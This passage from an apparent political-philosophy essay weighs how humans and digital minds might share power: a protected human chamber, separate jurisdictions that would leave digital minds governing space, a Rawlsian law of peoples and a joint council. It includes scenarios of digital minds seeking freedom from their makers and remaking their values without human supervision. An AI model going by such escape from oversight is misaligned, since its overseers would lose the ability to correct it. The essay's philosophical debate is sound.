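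Emma would have more say under a human chamber than she has under the company, because she could still vote for members of the other chamber. But if that chamber passed a law freeing her from the company that made her, the human chamber could reject it, and her vote would not have changed what mattered most to her.

### Separate jurisdictions

Digital minds could instead have their own jurisdictions from the start, while humans kept exclusive political authority in theirs. In the most ambitious version, humans would govern the Earth and digital minds would govern the rest of the accessible universe. Digital minds could visit human territory to work and trade but could not vote there.

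If the two sides later decided to unite, they would be much more like the American states of 1787. The digital side would have its own government and could refuse to join if it disliked the terms. Humans might have chosen the values of the first digital minds, but a self-governing digital society would have had time to question those values and make later minds without human supervision. If it then promised humans an equal chamber, a compact theorist could reasonably say it should keep the promise.

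Digital minds might never want to unite with humans, however. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar recall Aristotle's remark that gods do not need to live in the city, and ask whether the same could be true of artificial persons. Without a union, digital minds would not vote in human elections, so humans would not need a protected chamber, but they would need a powerful neighbour to respect their borders. That neighbour might come to resent how much energy humans used if the same energy could support far more digital lives.

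Separation would also leave out digital minds that lived permanently in human territory. If a company in Denmark created a mind that worked there for thirty years, it would be strange to call that mind a visitor from a digital state it had never belonged to. The existence of a digital state would not weaken the mind's claim to a vote in Denmark.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask but do not answer whether humans and artificial persons should share one constitution or live as two groups under something like a law of peoples. Rawls used that phrase for the principles that should govern relations between independent peoples. In his version, peoples are equal whatever their size and must keep their treaties. Humans could therefore claim equal standing without claiming that each human vote should count a thousand times as much as a digital one. But equal standing would entitle humans only to make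 treaties as equals, not to hold half the seats in a legislature that governed digital minds.

One constitution would be more practical if humans and digital minds shared workplaces, courts and cities, because the same laws would have to cover both, while two would make more sense if the groups mostly lived apart. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also ask whether a human could opt in to the constitution for artificial persons, and vice versa. If even one in a thousand of the 8 trillion digital minds joined the human constitution and gained a vote, they would be as numerous as humans. Humans could instead offer them the protection of human courts without a vote, which would be easier to justify if they could still vote under the digital constitution.

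Two separate peoples would still have to agree on some things, such as the use of Earth orbits or the heat from data centres. They could set up a joint council for those subjects, with one vote for each people. Humans would then have equal weight by genuine agreement and could block, for example, a new rule on data centres in the Arctic, but they would have no say in how digital minds taxed or governed one another.
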